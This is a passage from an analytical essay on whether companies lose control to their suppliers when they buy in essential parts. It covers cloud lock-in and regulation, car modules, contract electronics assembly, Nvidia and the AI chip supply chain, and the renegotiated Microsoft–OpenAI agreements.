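Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026) points out that the commitments are non-binding and that Amazon is not being investigated. The promises to the regulator are indeed non-binding, but both companies also agreed to write the new transfer terms into customers' contracts, where customers can enforce them. The bigger weakness is that the changes deal mostly with data transfer, the easiest of the five costs to remove. Connecting two data centres does not make it easier to move a program written around one provider's database.

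The CMA seems to have come round to a similar view. On 16 October it reported on progress and said further steps could improve customers' choice. On 19 November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began asking developers how they use access controls and Kubernetes, an open system, supported by all the large providers, for running programs across many machines. Amazon, by contrast, argues in *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) that the spread of AI services across IT tools gives customers more freedom to choose than they have ever had.

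The CMA has gone further on licensing because it saw no real progress from Microsoft after the 2025 decision. It opened its investigation in May 2026 and in October proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Possible rules would cover how Microsoft bundles its products and how easily other developers can connect to them, according to Telecompaper's *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (2026). The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027.

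### The European rules

The European Union's Data Act gives customers of cloud providers of every size a legal right to switch, under rules that have applied since 12 September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice before a customer starts moving to another provider or to its own servers. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible.

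Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers for switching only what it costs the provider. After that date, they may charge nothing. Customers who use two clouds side by side can still expect to pay the cost of transfers. The Act also allows penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a company in Snap's position could move its data for free and still owe most of its promised spending.

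The Act somewhat reduces the technical work of switching providers. Providers of basic infrastructure must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results elsewhere, and providers of other services must open their interfaces and let customers export their data in a usable format. No provider has to give rivals a copy of its own database or analysis software, so customers still have to do the rewriting.

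In November 2025 the European Commission also opened three inquiries under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Two of them asked whether AWS and Microsoft's cloud, Azure, should count as gatekeepers. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) that neither met the law's numerical thresholds. One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, which suits an app store or a social network much better than a service that companies buy.

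The Commission therefore judged the two on their size, their customers' switching costs and similar factors, and designated both as gatekeepers on 8 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reports that the Commission found the services' proprietary features made it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI services was deepening customers' dependence. The companies have six months to comply.

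It isn't yet clear how much this will change. Many of the gatekeeper duties concern things like app stores, search rankings and personal data. The third inquiry, which is still open, is meant to determine whether the law's existing duties suit the cloud.

### How far the case fits the claim

The first half of the claim, that customers underestimate demand, fits cloud computing poorly. Cloud customers generally rent because they do not know how much capacity they will need, which is a good reason, and they do not sign away rights in their own products when they rent. Microsoft kept the right to sell DOS to IBM's competitors, but Amazon never acquired the right to sell Dropbox's software to Dropbox's competitors.

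The later steps of this pattern fit cloud computing better than the earlier ones. A company becomes more dependent on its provider after the contract starts, as its engineers write more programs around the provider's services and learn more of its tools. AWS and Microsoft can then set prices and conditions that a large part of the economy has to accept. British and EU regulators have found much the same lock-in.

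But the providers' power seldom extends to their customers' own markets. People chose a PC partly for the programs its operating system could run, whereas they choose Snapchat because their friends use it, and few know or care whose servers it runs on. Google rents servers to Snap and competes with it for advertising through YouTube, but renting out the servers does not give Google Snap's network effects. Dropbox listed Amazon as a competitor in its prospectus. Amazon shut its consumer storage service, Amazon Drive, at the end of 2023, and Dropbox is still in business.

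The cloud customers most at risk are software companies that sell to other cloud customers. Elastic developed the search software Elasticsearch as open source, and in 2015 Amazon began selling it as a service of its own. Elastic changed its licence in 2021 to stop this, and Amazon responded with its own version, OpenSearch. Elastic still kept growing, and its yearly revenue had passed $1 billion by 2023.

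Microsoft's position as a supplier to the other two big cloud companies is the closest parallel to the PC story. Amazon and Google need its software to win customers who depend on it, and Microsoft decides what they pay and which products they can have. That power comes largely from Windows and the business software that grew up around it long before the cloud existed. Amazon and Google sell their own databases, but a company whose programs were built for Microsoft's SQL Server has to adapt those programs before switching.

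## Cases where buying in did not cost control

The PC, Android and the cloud are well-known cases largely because the suppliers did so well. Many companies buy in important parts and keep control, but hardly anyone writes about them. In cars and electronics assembly, for example, buyers handed over a great deal of work and still set the terms.

### Carmakers copied the PC industry, then stopped

In the late 1990s several carmakers tried to make their industry more like the personal computer industry. *Agency, Structure, and the Dominance of OEMs*, by Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, studies nine carmakers between 1997 and 2007, including Ford, General Motors, Fiat, Hyundai and Toyota. (OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means a carmaker.) Most of the interviews date from 1998 to 2003, before anyone knew how the plan would turn out, so hindsight is less of a problem than with the recollections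 of IBM's managers.

American and European carmakers planned to divide the car into large modules, such as the seats, the instrument panel and the front end, and let suppliers design and build them. They wanted to do this because they lagged behind Toyota in productivity and quality and their factories earned poor returns, not because of low forecasts. Outsourcing would cut the labour they put into each car and take assets off their books. Chrysler and Fiat had also lost many of the engineers who could have done the work. General Motors spun off its parts business, Delphi, in 1999, and Ford spun off Visteon in 2000.

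Some observers expected the suppliers to take over. The consultancy Bain predicted in 1999 that giant suppliers would soon design standard systems for several carmakers at once. Fine, the MIT professor, wrote in 1998 that Chrysler was acting as Compaq had, pushing the whole car industry in the direction the computer industry had gone.

Ford's purchasing staff began to worry about becoming dependent on a module supplier with poor quality. Fiat's engineers feared that suppliers wouldn't share technology they had developed for Fiat's competitors. Some carmakers' engineers redid the suppliers' design work to check it, which used up part of the saving. Suppliers complained that carmakers wouldn't let them take charge or earn enough to improve. Fiat dropped the modular strategy by 2001 and by 2005 was bringing the design of core products back in-house. Ford quietly disbanded its modularity task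 force in 2003. Carmakers went on outsourcing, but they kept the job of designing the whole vehicle and specifying its parts.

Jacobides and colleagues report that carmakers kept 70–80% or more of their industry's value between 1984 and 2004, while in computers much of the value moved to specialised suppliers. The seat business is better evidence of control, because that figure measures only money. In 2005 carmakers bought 70% of their seats as complete modules from a single supplier. In 2015 they bought only 30% that way. For the rest, they bought the components in bulk and hired another firm to assemble them. Johnson Controls, the world's largest seat maker, could not stop them and decided to sell its seat business.

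Jacobides and colleagues give several reasons why the carmakers came out on top:

- **Closed designs.** Each carmaker set its own specifications, so a module made for one didn't fit another's cars. Suppliers repeatedly proposed standard parts, and the carmakers refused.
- **Responsibility for quality.** Regulators and courts generally hold the carmaker responsible for defects and recalls. It therefore has to understand the whole vehicle, and few suppliers wanted to take that job on.
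- **The customer.** Carmakers own the brands and control what dealers sell. Drivers choose a Ford and seldom know who made the seats.
- **Time.** A car model lasts four to six years, so managers could notice a mistake and reverse it. IBM had far less time before the PC clones arrived.

The closed designs probably mattered most. Without them, a supplier could have sold one standard module to every carmaker, as Intel sold its processors to every PC maker. But the carmakers reversed course before any supplier had such a module, so the case is good evidence about how to avoid losing control but little evidence about how to regain it.

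### Contract assembly

Electronics companies outsourced on a large scale to contract manufacturers, which build products that other companies design and sell. *Exploring the Risks of Value Chain Modularity* (Sturgeon, 2003), which drew on 108 interviews in the industry, reports that the combined sales of the five largest contract manufacturers rose from $6.6 billion in 1994 to $56.4 billion in 2001.

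Companies turned to contract manufacturers partly because they had underestimated demand. A manager at one company told Sturgeon's team that its sales had grown from 24 million units a year to 40 million in a few years, and that it could never have expanded its own factories that fast. The company turned to a supplier, much as the claim predicts, but the contract manufacturers did not gain the power to set terms for their customers.

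This is partly because the customer reveals little of value to the contractor. It sends a Gerber file, a standard type of file that maps where each component sits on the circuit board, but most of the valuable design is inside the chips and the software. Three firms dominated the market for the machines that place the components, so a rival contractor could build the same board from the same file. Software written for the product runs equally well whoever assembled the hardware.

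Profits in contract manufacturing were also thin. In their 2000 financial years, Solectron, a manufacturer whose customers included Cisco, kept about 3.5 cents of every dollar of sales as net profit, while Cisco, which sold networking equipment, kept about 14 cents.

Apple still relies on outside companies for substantially all of its manufacturing, at least in part, according to a company disclosure reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Now Makes About 25% of iPhones in India After China Pivot* (2026) reports that Apple assembled about 55 million iPhones in India in 2025, up from 36 million the year before. Some assemblers work in both countries, so the shift doesn't prove that Apple can easily replace them. But Apple decides where they build, and neither app developers nor customers had to change anything when production moved.

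Apple has much less say over the price of memory chips. Apple (2026) reported a gross margin of 47.9% for the quarter that ended in September, but it expects the figure to drop in the holiday quarter as memory costs rise, according to The Irish Times' *Apple forecasts margin drop in holiday quarter as rising memory costs bite* (2026). The memory makers are earning more at Apple's expense, but they don't control it because their chips follow common standards. Apple can buy from any of them that has stock, and none of them can dictate what an iPhone does.

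Outsourcing assembly can also go wrong when the supplier learns enough to compete with the buyer. Sturgeon's example is RCA, the American maker of radios and televisions, which handed production and eventually design to Japanese firms that later displaced it. Buyers seem to have remembered this in the 1990s, when they gave most of their new business to North American contractors that had no brands of their own, partly because they feared Taiwanese firms would copy their designs.

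Sturgeon also saw signs that buyers were becoming more dependent. Contractors increasingly wanted complete design files, and some were starting to manage stock and deliveries. One company calculated that leaving its distribution partner would take a year and 150 person-months of programming, because the two firms' software had become so closely integrated.

### When the forecast was too high

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, Cisco's purchasing staff ordered two or three times the components they needed. Parts were scarce, and they thought being unable to ship was the worst mistake they could make. strategy+business reports that Cisco's stock of raw parts grew by more than 300% in one quarter of 2000. Then demand collapsed, and in spring 2001 Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory.

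Outsourcing passed less of this loss on to contract manufacturers than one might expect. Solectron's *Form 10-K* (2002) reports that the company's main supply contracts made customers responsible for parts it had ordered to meet their forecasts. Solectron could sell the surplus back to them, although this could take a year and some telecoms customers were short of money. One of Sturgeon's interviewees estimated that the major contract manufacturers together wrote off only about $200 million of inventory in 2000, less than a tenth of Cisco's charge. This is one person's estimate, and it covers the year before the worst of the slump.

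Much of the surplus had no other use because contractors couldn't put custom parts in anyone else's products. Custom parts made up only 10–15% of the parts in a typical product but 80–90% of the cost of its materials. Suppliers absorbed some of the loss when Cisco settled purchase commitments for $129 million less than the $329 million it had set aside for them.

The contractors suffered more from idle factories. During the boom, Nortel, Lucent, Ericsson and others had sold them dozens of plants and signed contracts for them to keep making the same products for two to five years. When orders dried up, the contractors owned the buildings and employed the workers. Solectron cut 20,000 jobs. Its sales fell from $18.7 billion in its 2001 financial year to $12.3 billion in 2002, when it lost $3.1 billion, mostly from writing down the value of companies it had bought.

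Buying in kept the equipment makers from owning too many factories, but they still ordered too many parts. The slump also gave them more bargaining power, because contractors with empty plants needed the work. The equipment makers pressed their contractors to move production to cheaper countries as fast as possible.

### Five conditions for losing control

The cases suggest that a supplier is more likely to gain control under these conditions:

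1. Other firms write software or build accessories to fit the supplier's part.
2. The supplier may sell the same part to the buyer's rivals.
3. No second source can supply the part.
4. The buyer lacks the knowledge to replace the part, or loses it.
5. Users choose the product by the part inside it.

The table scores each case on the five conditions, and on whether the buyer underestimated demand.

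| | PC operating system | Android | Cloud | Car modules | Contract assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer underestimated demand | Officially | Perhaps, for watches | Seldom | No | Sometimes |
| Complements fit the part | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Supplier may sell it to rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom the same module | Capacity, not the product |
| No second source | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
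| Buyer can't replace it | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Often |
| Users choose by the part | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Supplier gained control** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Partly** | **No** | **No** |

Some of these scores are debatable. Cloud gets "partly" for complements because the programs that depend on a provider's services mostly belong to its customers. It gets "partly" for second sources because several companies rent out similar servers, but only Amazon sells its databases.

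Of the conditions for keeping control, knowing how to make what a company buys fits these cases worst. IBM had plenty of people who could write an operating system, but it lost control because customers wanted programs that ran on Microsoft's. Many companies that use contract assemblers keep control without owning factories because another assembler can do the job. Knowledge seems to matter more for avoiding RCA's fate and for recovering control, since Fiat could take design back only by rebuilding its own engineering.

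Underestimating demand doesn't predict loss of control well either. Electronics companies sometimes underestimated demand and kept control, while phone makers lost control to Google even though there is little evidence that they had misjudged the phone market. A low forecast may still encourage a buyer to sign away rights, but control depends more on which rights the buyer gives up than on its reasons for giving them up.

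### What so few cases can prove

Five cases can show that companies do not always lose control when they buy in an essential part. Contract assembly alone is enough to establish this, and the car industry shows that a company can outsource most of its parts and still run the industry.

These cases can't show how often suppliers gain control. Suppose that companies make 200 such deals and the supplier gains control in 10 of them. If historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 190, suppliers will have gained control in two-thirds of the published cases, although the true rate is 5%. Adding cars and assembly makes the sample less lopsided but not random. Jacobides and colleagues point out that computers and cars lie near opposite extremes, which leaves the more typical industries in between unexplored.

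These cases also cannot show which condition determines whether the buyer keeps control. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table covers five at most. Complements, second sources and users' preferences also tend to go together. With DOS, complements and customers' preferences reinforced each other and kept rivals out, so the three conditions are hard to separate even in principle. A better test would compare an industry that has plenty of complements but several suppliers of the part with one that has a single supplier and no complements.

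The scores also benefit from hindsight. When IBM signed its contract with Microsoft in November 1980, hardly any programs existed for the new operating system. CP/M was a well-established alternative, IBM could have written its own system given time, and customers were going to buy the machine because IBM's name was on it. Of the five conditions, only Microsoft's right to sell the system to other manufacturers was clearly present. It was also the only one the contract could have changed.

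## AI chips: low forecasts and concentrated suppliers

Historians rely on memoirs and interviews to work out what IBM and Microsoft expected in 1980. The evidence on AI chips is better because market analysts publish forecasts with dates. Most AI computing runs on accelerators, processors that do thousands of simple calculations at once, and Nvidia sells most of them. It calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because it first designed them for graphics.

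### How far the forecasts fell short

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, one market model forecast AI computing chip sales of about $43 billion that year and $125 billion in 2027. In the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia's data centre business took in $75.2 billion, or 60% of the forecast for all of 2027. This comparison comes from *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), a review of old forecasts by an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, who doesn't say whose model it was. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, or 86% of the 2027 forecast.

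The comparison is unfair to the forecasters because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips. But even if those made up a third of the October revenue, the chips alone would have brought in $72 billion, more than half of the model's full-year forecast for all chip makers.

Bajarin's other examples include forecasts for CoWoS, the process that TSMC uses to join an accelerator's processor to its memory.

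| Forecast | Made in | Predicted | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, 2025 | August 2023 | 25,000–30,000 wafers a month | Over 80,000 (estimate) |
| Memory chip sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130bn | $165bn |
| Memory chip sales, 2026 | 2024 | $214bn | $550–570bn (estimate) |
| All chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645bn | $630.5bn |
| All chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718bn | $795.6bn |

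Analysts forecast the chip industry as a whole fairly well but mostly underestimated how much of the money would go to AI and to the parts around the accelerator. The packaging forecast gave a low chance of a shortage after 2024, but TSMC said in July 2026 that packaging supply was still tight enough to limit its customers' growth.

Bajarin chose these examples, and his firm sells much higher forecasts. He also reports a forecast that was too high. Technology chiefs in one survey expected nearly every company to be using generative AI by the end of 2024, but later surveys found it in production at 30% of companies that year and 39% in 2025.

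Forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which has to pay for the chips, were also too low. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, put the largest AI company's revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

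Some forecasts of AI's abilities were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecaster expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and the best result was about 41%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Someone could therefore have been roughly right about the technology in 2025 and still badly underestimated how many chips people would buy to run it.

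However, most of these forecasts came from outsiders, while the claim about low forecasts concerns what buyers and suppliers believed when they made their deals. Nvidia has provided some direct evidence. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that memory prices had risen more than the company expected.

### What holds buyers to Nvidia

Nvidia introduced CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made code for common calculations, in 2006. *Intel's Fall from Grace*, a column in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that CUDA is free but works only with Nvidia's GPUs. Programmers can use CUDA's ready-made code for the heavy arithmetic in an AI program. To move that program to another company's chips, someone has to replace the parts that rely on CUDA, then test and tune the program until it runs as fast as before. The column compares Nvidia's position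 to that of Intel and Microsoft combined, because Nvidia owns both the processor and the software that programs depend on.

Suppose moving a company's programs off Nvidia's chips costs $20 million, and a rival's chips cost $5,000 less each. The move pays for itself at 4,000 chips. A hospital with 50 chips would save only $250,000, so it would stay with Nvidia, while an AI developer with 200,000 would save $1 billion. CUDA is therefore a much greater barrier to switching for small customers than for large ones. Coding agents could make switching easier by lowering the cost of rewriting programs, as the CMA expects them to do for moves between clouds.

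Networking also makes it harder for large customers to switch suppliers. The biggest AI models need thousands of chips that split the work and constantly exchange results. If the chips spend 30% of their time waiting for one another, 10,000 of them do the work of 7,000. Nvidia sells the links within and between racks of chips, and increasingly sells the whole rack as one product. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that cloud operators now have to weigh networking, memory, power and cooling as well as the GPU. A rival with a good chip has to match Nvidia in all these areas, and a customer that wants to leave has to replace racks.

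Selling whole systems also raises what Nvidia earns from each customer. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said the company could sell about $18 billion of equipment per gigawatt of data centre capacity with its Hopper chips, and about $40 billion with its newest system, Vera Rubin.

Nvidia has also reserved much of the supply its rivals would need. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Manufacturing Dive, and then to $390 billion by October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Much of the July increase was for memory, and some of it probably reflected rapidly rising memory prices rather than more chips. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* that this buying leaves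 rivals without enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. A customer who thinks a rival's accelerator is just as good may still buy Nvidia's because the rival can't deliver 100,000 of them.

The commitments are risky for Nvidia. Its cost of sales was about $29 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years, although the company expects rapid growth. Cisco's 2001 write-off followed a much smaller buying spree. Before Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, he had apparently begun to question whether the strategy could last, according to Tom's Hardware.

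Nvidia finances some of its customers too. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It also guarantees a minimum income to some smaller cloud companies, called neoclouds, that rent out AI chips. The guarantee helps them borrow money to build data centres, and in return Nvidia gets a share of their rental revenue above the minimum. Nvidia expects AI developers that rely on its financial backing to provide about a quarter of its business next year. These customers probably couldn't buy nearly as much from a supplier that offered only chips.

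### Packaging, memory and lithography

Nvidia designs its accelerators but has relied on TSMC to make its chips since 1998. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits onto silicon.

*Intel's Fall from Grace* reports that Intel greatly overestimated its ability to make its next two generations of chips without ASML's EUV machines, while TSMC adopted the technology in 2019. Intel, which made its own chips, lost its lead in manufacturing partly because it was slow to depend on an outside supplier.

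An accelerator can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. Before the parts can be used for AI, TSMC has to package them by mounting the processor and memory stacks on a shared base with very short connections between them.

The scarcest of these inputs limits how many accelerators the industry can make. If there are processors for 100 accelerators, packaging for 80 and memory for 70, the industry can make only 70, and extra processors would not help. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* argues that high-bandwidth memory, packaging and electricity are currently in short supply, rather than processors.

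### The memory shortage of 2026

High-bandwidth memory takes up factory capacity that would otherwise make ordinary memory, which AI data centres also need in large quantities, so the shortage spread to ordinary memory. Manufacturing Dive reports that Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were competing for chips and that customers were waiting longer for AI servers. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that memory costs raised the prices of some AI servers by more than 15%.

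Nvidia warned in August that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, would fall from 75% to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. At the midpoint of that range, the cost of making $100 worth of products rises from $25 to $28.50, or 14%. Nvidia planned to raise prices in early 2027 but expected its margin to recover only to 72–73%, so even the most powerful buyer of memory expected to absorb part of the higher memory cost.

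In August Nvidia expected supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026) forecasts that the memory shortage will last through 2028. Customers' forecasts at the time implied that Nvidia's sales would double in its next financial year, while supply allowed growth of about 70%. On those figures, Nvidia would have left 15% of demand unmet. The gap may be smaller, since Nvidia raised its own forecast in November, according to Shilov, and buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need, as Cisco's purchasing staff did.

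Low forecasts probably helped cause the shortage. A memory maker that believed the 2024 forecast of flat sales in 2026 and 2027 had no reason to build more factories. Memory companies may have had better forecasts of their own, but they did not expand enough to meet demand.

Nvidia has responded by designing its own version of high-bandwidth memory, which TrendForce says moves up to 30% more data and uses 15% less power. If Nvidia owns the design, it may be able to have any of the three companies make it, in the way that Apple could move its processors from Samsung to TSMC.

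### How concentrated each layer is

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to compare the layers of the AI stack. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 625 = 2,500, and a single firm gives 10,000. American antitrust agencies call a market with an HHI above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

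| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Top three, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of AI models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

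Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators, but reports that one firm supplies about 86% of them. That share alone would add 7,396 to the index, nearly as much as TSMC's share adds to the index for packaging.

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises steeply upstream, while most public debate is about the models at the downstream end. The pattern seems sound, but some of the scores depend heavily on how the market is defined. The cloud score uses worldwide revenue, but a British hospital choosing a cloud provider is in a more concentrated market. The CMA's shares for basic cloud infrastructure in Britain and the European Economic Area give an index between 1,825 and 3,300 from Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. The model score comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out most people who use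 ChatGPT directly. If the index is calculated by country instead of by company, the model layer scores over 5,000, because nearly all the leading models come from the United States and China.

### Does concentration give suppliers power?

A high index doesn't prove that a supplier can dictate terms. Akimitsu accepts this and cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who argues that a firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals. It may also be unable to raise prices if competitors can enter easily or its customers are powerful. But Akimitsu argues that each of these layers is a single step for which buyers have no good substitute, so a high index there reflects a real bottleneck.

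That answer is convincing for lithography and packaging but does not account for powerful customers. ASML has only a handful of customers for its most advanced machines and would suffer badly if it lost one. Memory scores about half as high as packaging, yet it was memory prices that cut into Nvidia's margin in 2026. Three memory makers can charge high prices while memory is scarce, but prices will fall if they build too many factories, even if their market shares and the index stay the same. The index also leaves out complements such as software, so a chip with CUDA behind it scores the same as one without.

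Akimitsu also argues that losing an upstream input is a bigger threat than paying more for it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. Suppose an accelerator costs $5,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium, a metal used in some chips. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the accelerator costs $9 more to make, or less than 0.2%. But if the maker can't get gallium at all, it can't make the accelerator. China has already restricted gallium exports.

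The argument works for minerals, where Akimitsu tests it, but much less well for memory. If memory makes up 25% of a server's cost and its price rises by 60%, the server costs 15% more, about the size of the increases Futurum reports. Price and availability are also hard to separate in a shortage, because suppliers ration what they have by charging more. Buyers who can't pay go without memory, and Nvidia makes that more likely for everyone else by paying for its share years ahead.

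### Chips that the buyers design

The largest customers have responded by designing their own accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium. According to The Next Platform, these companies buy enough accelerators to justify the design cost, and their own chips cost less than Nvidia's but do fewer things. An Nvidia GPU can also run scientific simulations and produce graphics.

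If a company spends $600 million designing its own chip and each one saves $20,000 compared with buying from Nvidia, it breaks even at 30,000 chips. A hyperscaler passes that volume very quickly. Google and Amazon, like Apple, could also change processors without asking millions of outside developers to rewrite their programs, at least for their own work.

Outside customers also use these chips. Anthropic and Meta use Google's TPUs, and Anthropic and OpenAI use Amazon's Trainium. OpenAI is developing its own chip with Broadcom, an American company that designs custom chips with several large buyers. The Next Platform describes this partly as a way to put pressure on Nvidia, and the announcement of an accelerator by Elon Musk's companies as a negotiating tactic. Planning a chip can save a buyer money even if the chip is never made. If the plan persuades Nvidia to take 5% off a $20 billion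 order, the buyer saves $1 billion.

Broadcom's sales are a rough measure of how widely custom chips are used. According to Bajarin, it sold $10.8 billion of AI chips in its second quarter of 2026. That is about a seventh of Nvidia's data centre revenue over a similar period. The ratio isn't a market share, because Broadcom's figure includes networking chips and other companies also help design custom accelerators. Custom chips cost less, so their share of the world's AI computing is probably larger than their share of sales.

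Amazon's purchases are a reason not to expect too much from custom chips. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by July 2028. Amazon presumably wants them partly because its cloud customers have programs that need CUDA, and partly because it can use every accelerator it can get.

Custom chips also don't relieve the bottlenecks further upstream. The Next Platform points out that only one manufacturer can really make and package these chips, and only three companies supply the memory. Google and Amazon stop paying Nvidia's margin on the accelerators they design, but they still compete with Nvidia for packaging and memory, much of which Nvidia has already reserved.

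Most customers other than the hyperscalers can't replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% over the previous quarter, to $49 billion, while its sales to neoclouds, businesses and others grew by 25%, to $40 billion. Kress said many customers outside the hyperscalers have "no interest in designing their own custom silicon". By financing neoclouds, Nvidia helps this part of the market grow and depends less on the hyperscalers, the customers most able to leave.

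### Did low forecasts create the suppliers' power?

Nvidia, TSMC and ASML had strong positions before anybody expected a boom. Nvidia had been building CUDA for 16 years when ChatGPT appeared. TSMC's lead came largely from making phone chips, and ASML's from a technology that nobody else had managed to sell. Chip buyers did not sign a contract like IBM's. The nearest equivalent is that thousands of researchers chose to write their programs with CUDA when AI was a small field and the tools were free. Each of them got a good deal, but none could bargain over what would happen if the field grew a thousandfold.

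In 2005, Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, suggested buying Nvidia for $20 billion, about ten times its annual revenue. The board rejected the idea because of the price and Intel's poor record with acquisitions. The board undervalued Nvidia, but CUDA did not exist yet, and hardly anyone could have predicted that graphics chips would run AI. Nvidia also might not have become as successful under Intel's ownership.

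Google is the best evidence that a better forecast would have helped. It began using its own AI chips in 2015, when few other companies thought they would need their own, and it is now one of the few large AI companies with a serious alternative to Nvidia. But Google could act on its forecast because it had so much AI work of its own. A start-up with the same foresight could not have designed a chip, and it would probably still have used CUDA.

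Low forecasts made the existing suppliers more powerful, because too few factories were ready when demand arrived. The effect is clearest in memory, where three companies sell similar products and buyers suddenly competed for everything they could make. It is less clear in packaging, where TSMC seems to have expanded about three times as much as analysts expected in 2023 and was still short of capacity.

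The power suppliers gain from a shortage normally ends with it, but contracts signed during the shortage can last much longer. OpenAI has existing and planned commitments to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, with deployments running through 2030. In August 2026 Nvidia secured a site in Portsmouth, Ohio, where SoftBank's energy company will host only Nvidia's equipment, with OpenAI as the first user. Nvidia expects to replace the chips there several times over 20 years, and new memory factories should open long before that period ends.

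## Cloud companies and model developers: who depends on whom

Most model developers rent the accelerators they train on from cloud companies. These developers are among the cloud companies' largest customers, and the cloud companies also sell access to their models and in several cases own shares in them. Outsiders can now see many of the terms of these deals, partly because Anthropic had to disclose its commitments to suppliers before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

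### Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which was then a research laboratory with hardly any revenue. OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. In 2020 Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Microsoft promised billions more, and Azure remained OpenAI's only cloud.

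OpenAI gave up exclusivity when it had almost nothing to sell, so the concession seemed minor, as IBM's did in 1980. The deal makes sense even without a low forecast of demand, because OpenAI wanted far more computing than it could pay for. It also kept a right that would matter only if its technology succeeded spectacularly. Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it.

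The two companies have renegotiated three times since ChatGPT took off.

| Date | What Microsoft gave up | What OpenAI gave up |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Being the only cloud for new capacity | The first chance to supply that capacity, which went to Microsoft, and a large new Azure order |
| October 2025 | That first chance, and exclusivity over products other than the API | $250 billion of further Azure purchases, and the sole say over whether it had reached AGI |
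| April 2026 | The exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and any revenue share above a cap | Its share of Microsoft's sales of those models, and the chance that AGI would end its own payments |

Under the October 2025 deal between Microsoft and OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025), an independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would have rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. It could also pursue AGI without OpenAI, and it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

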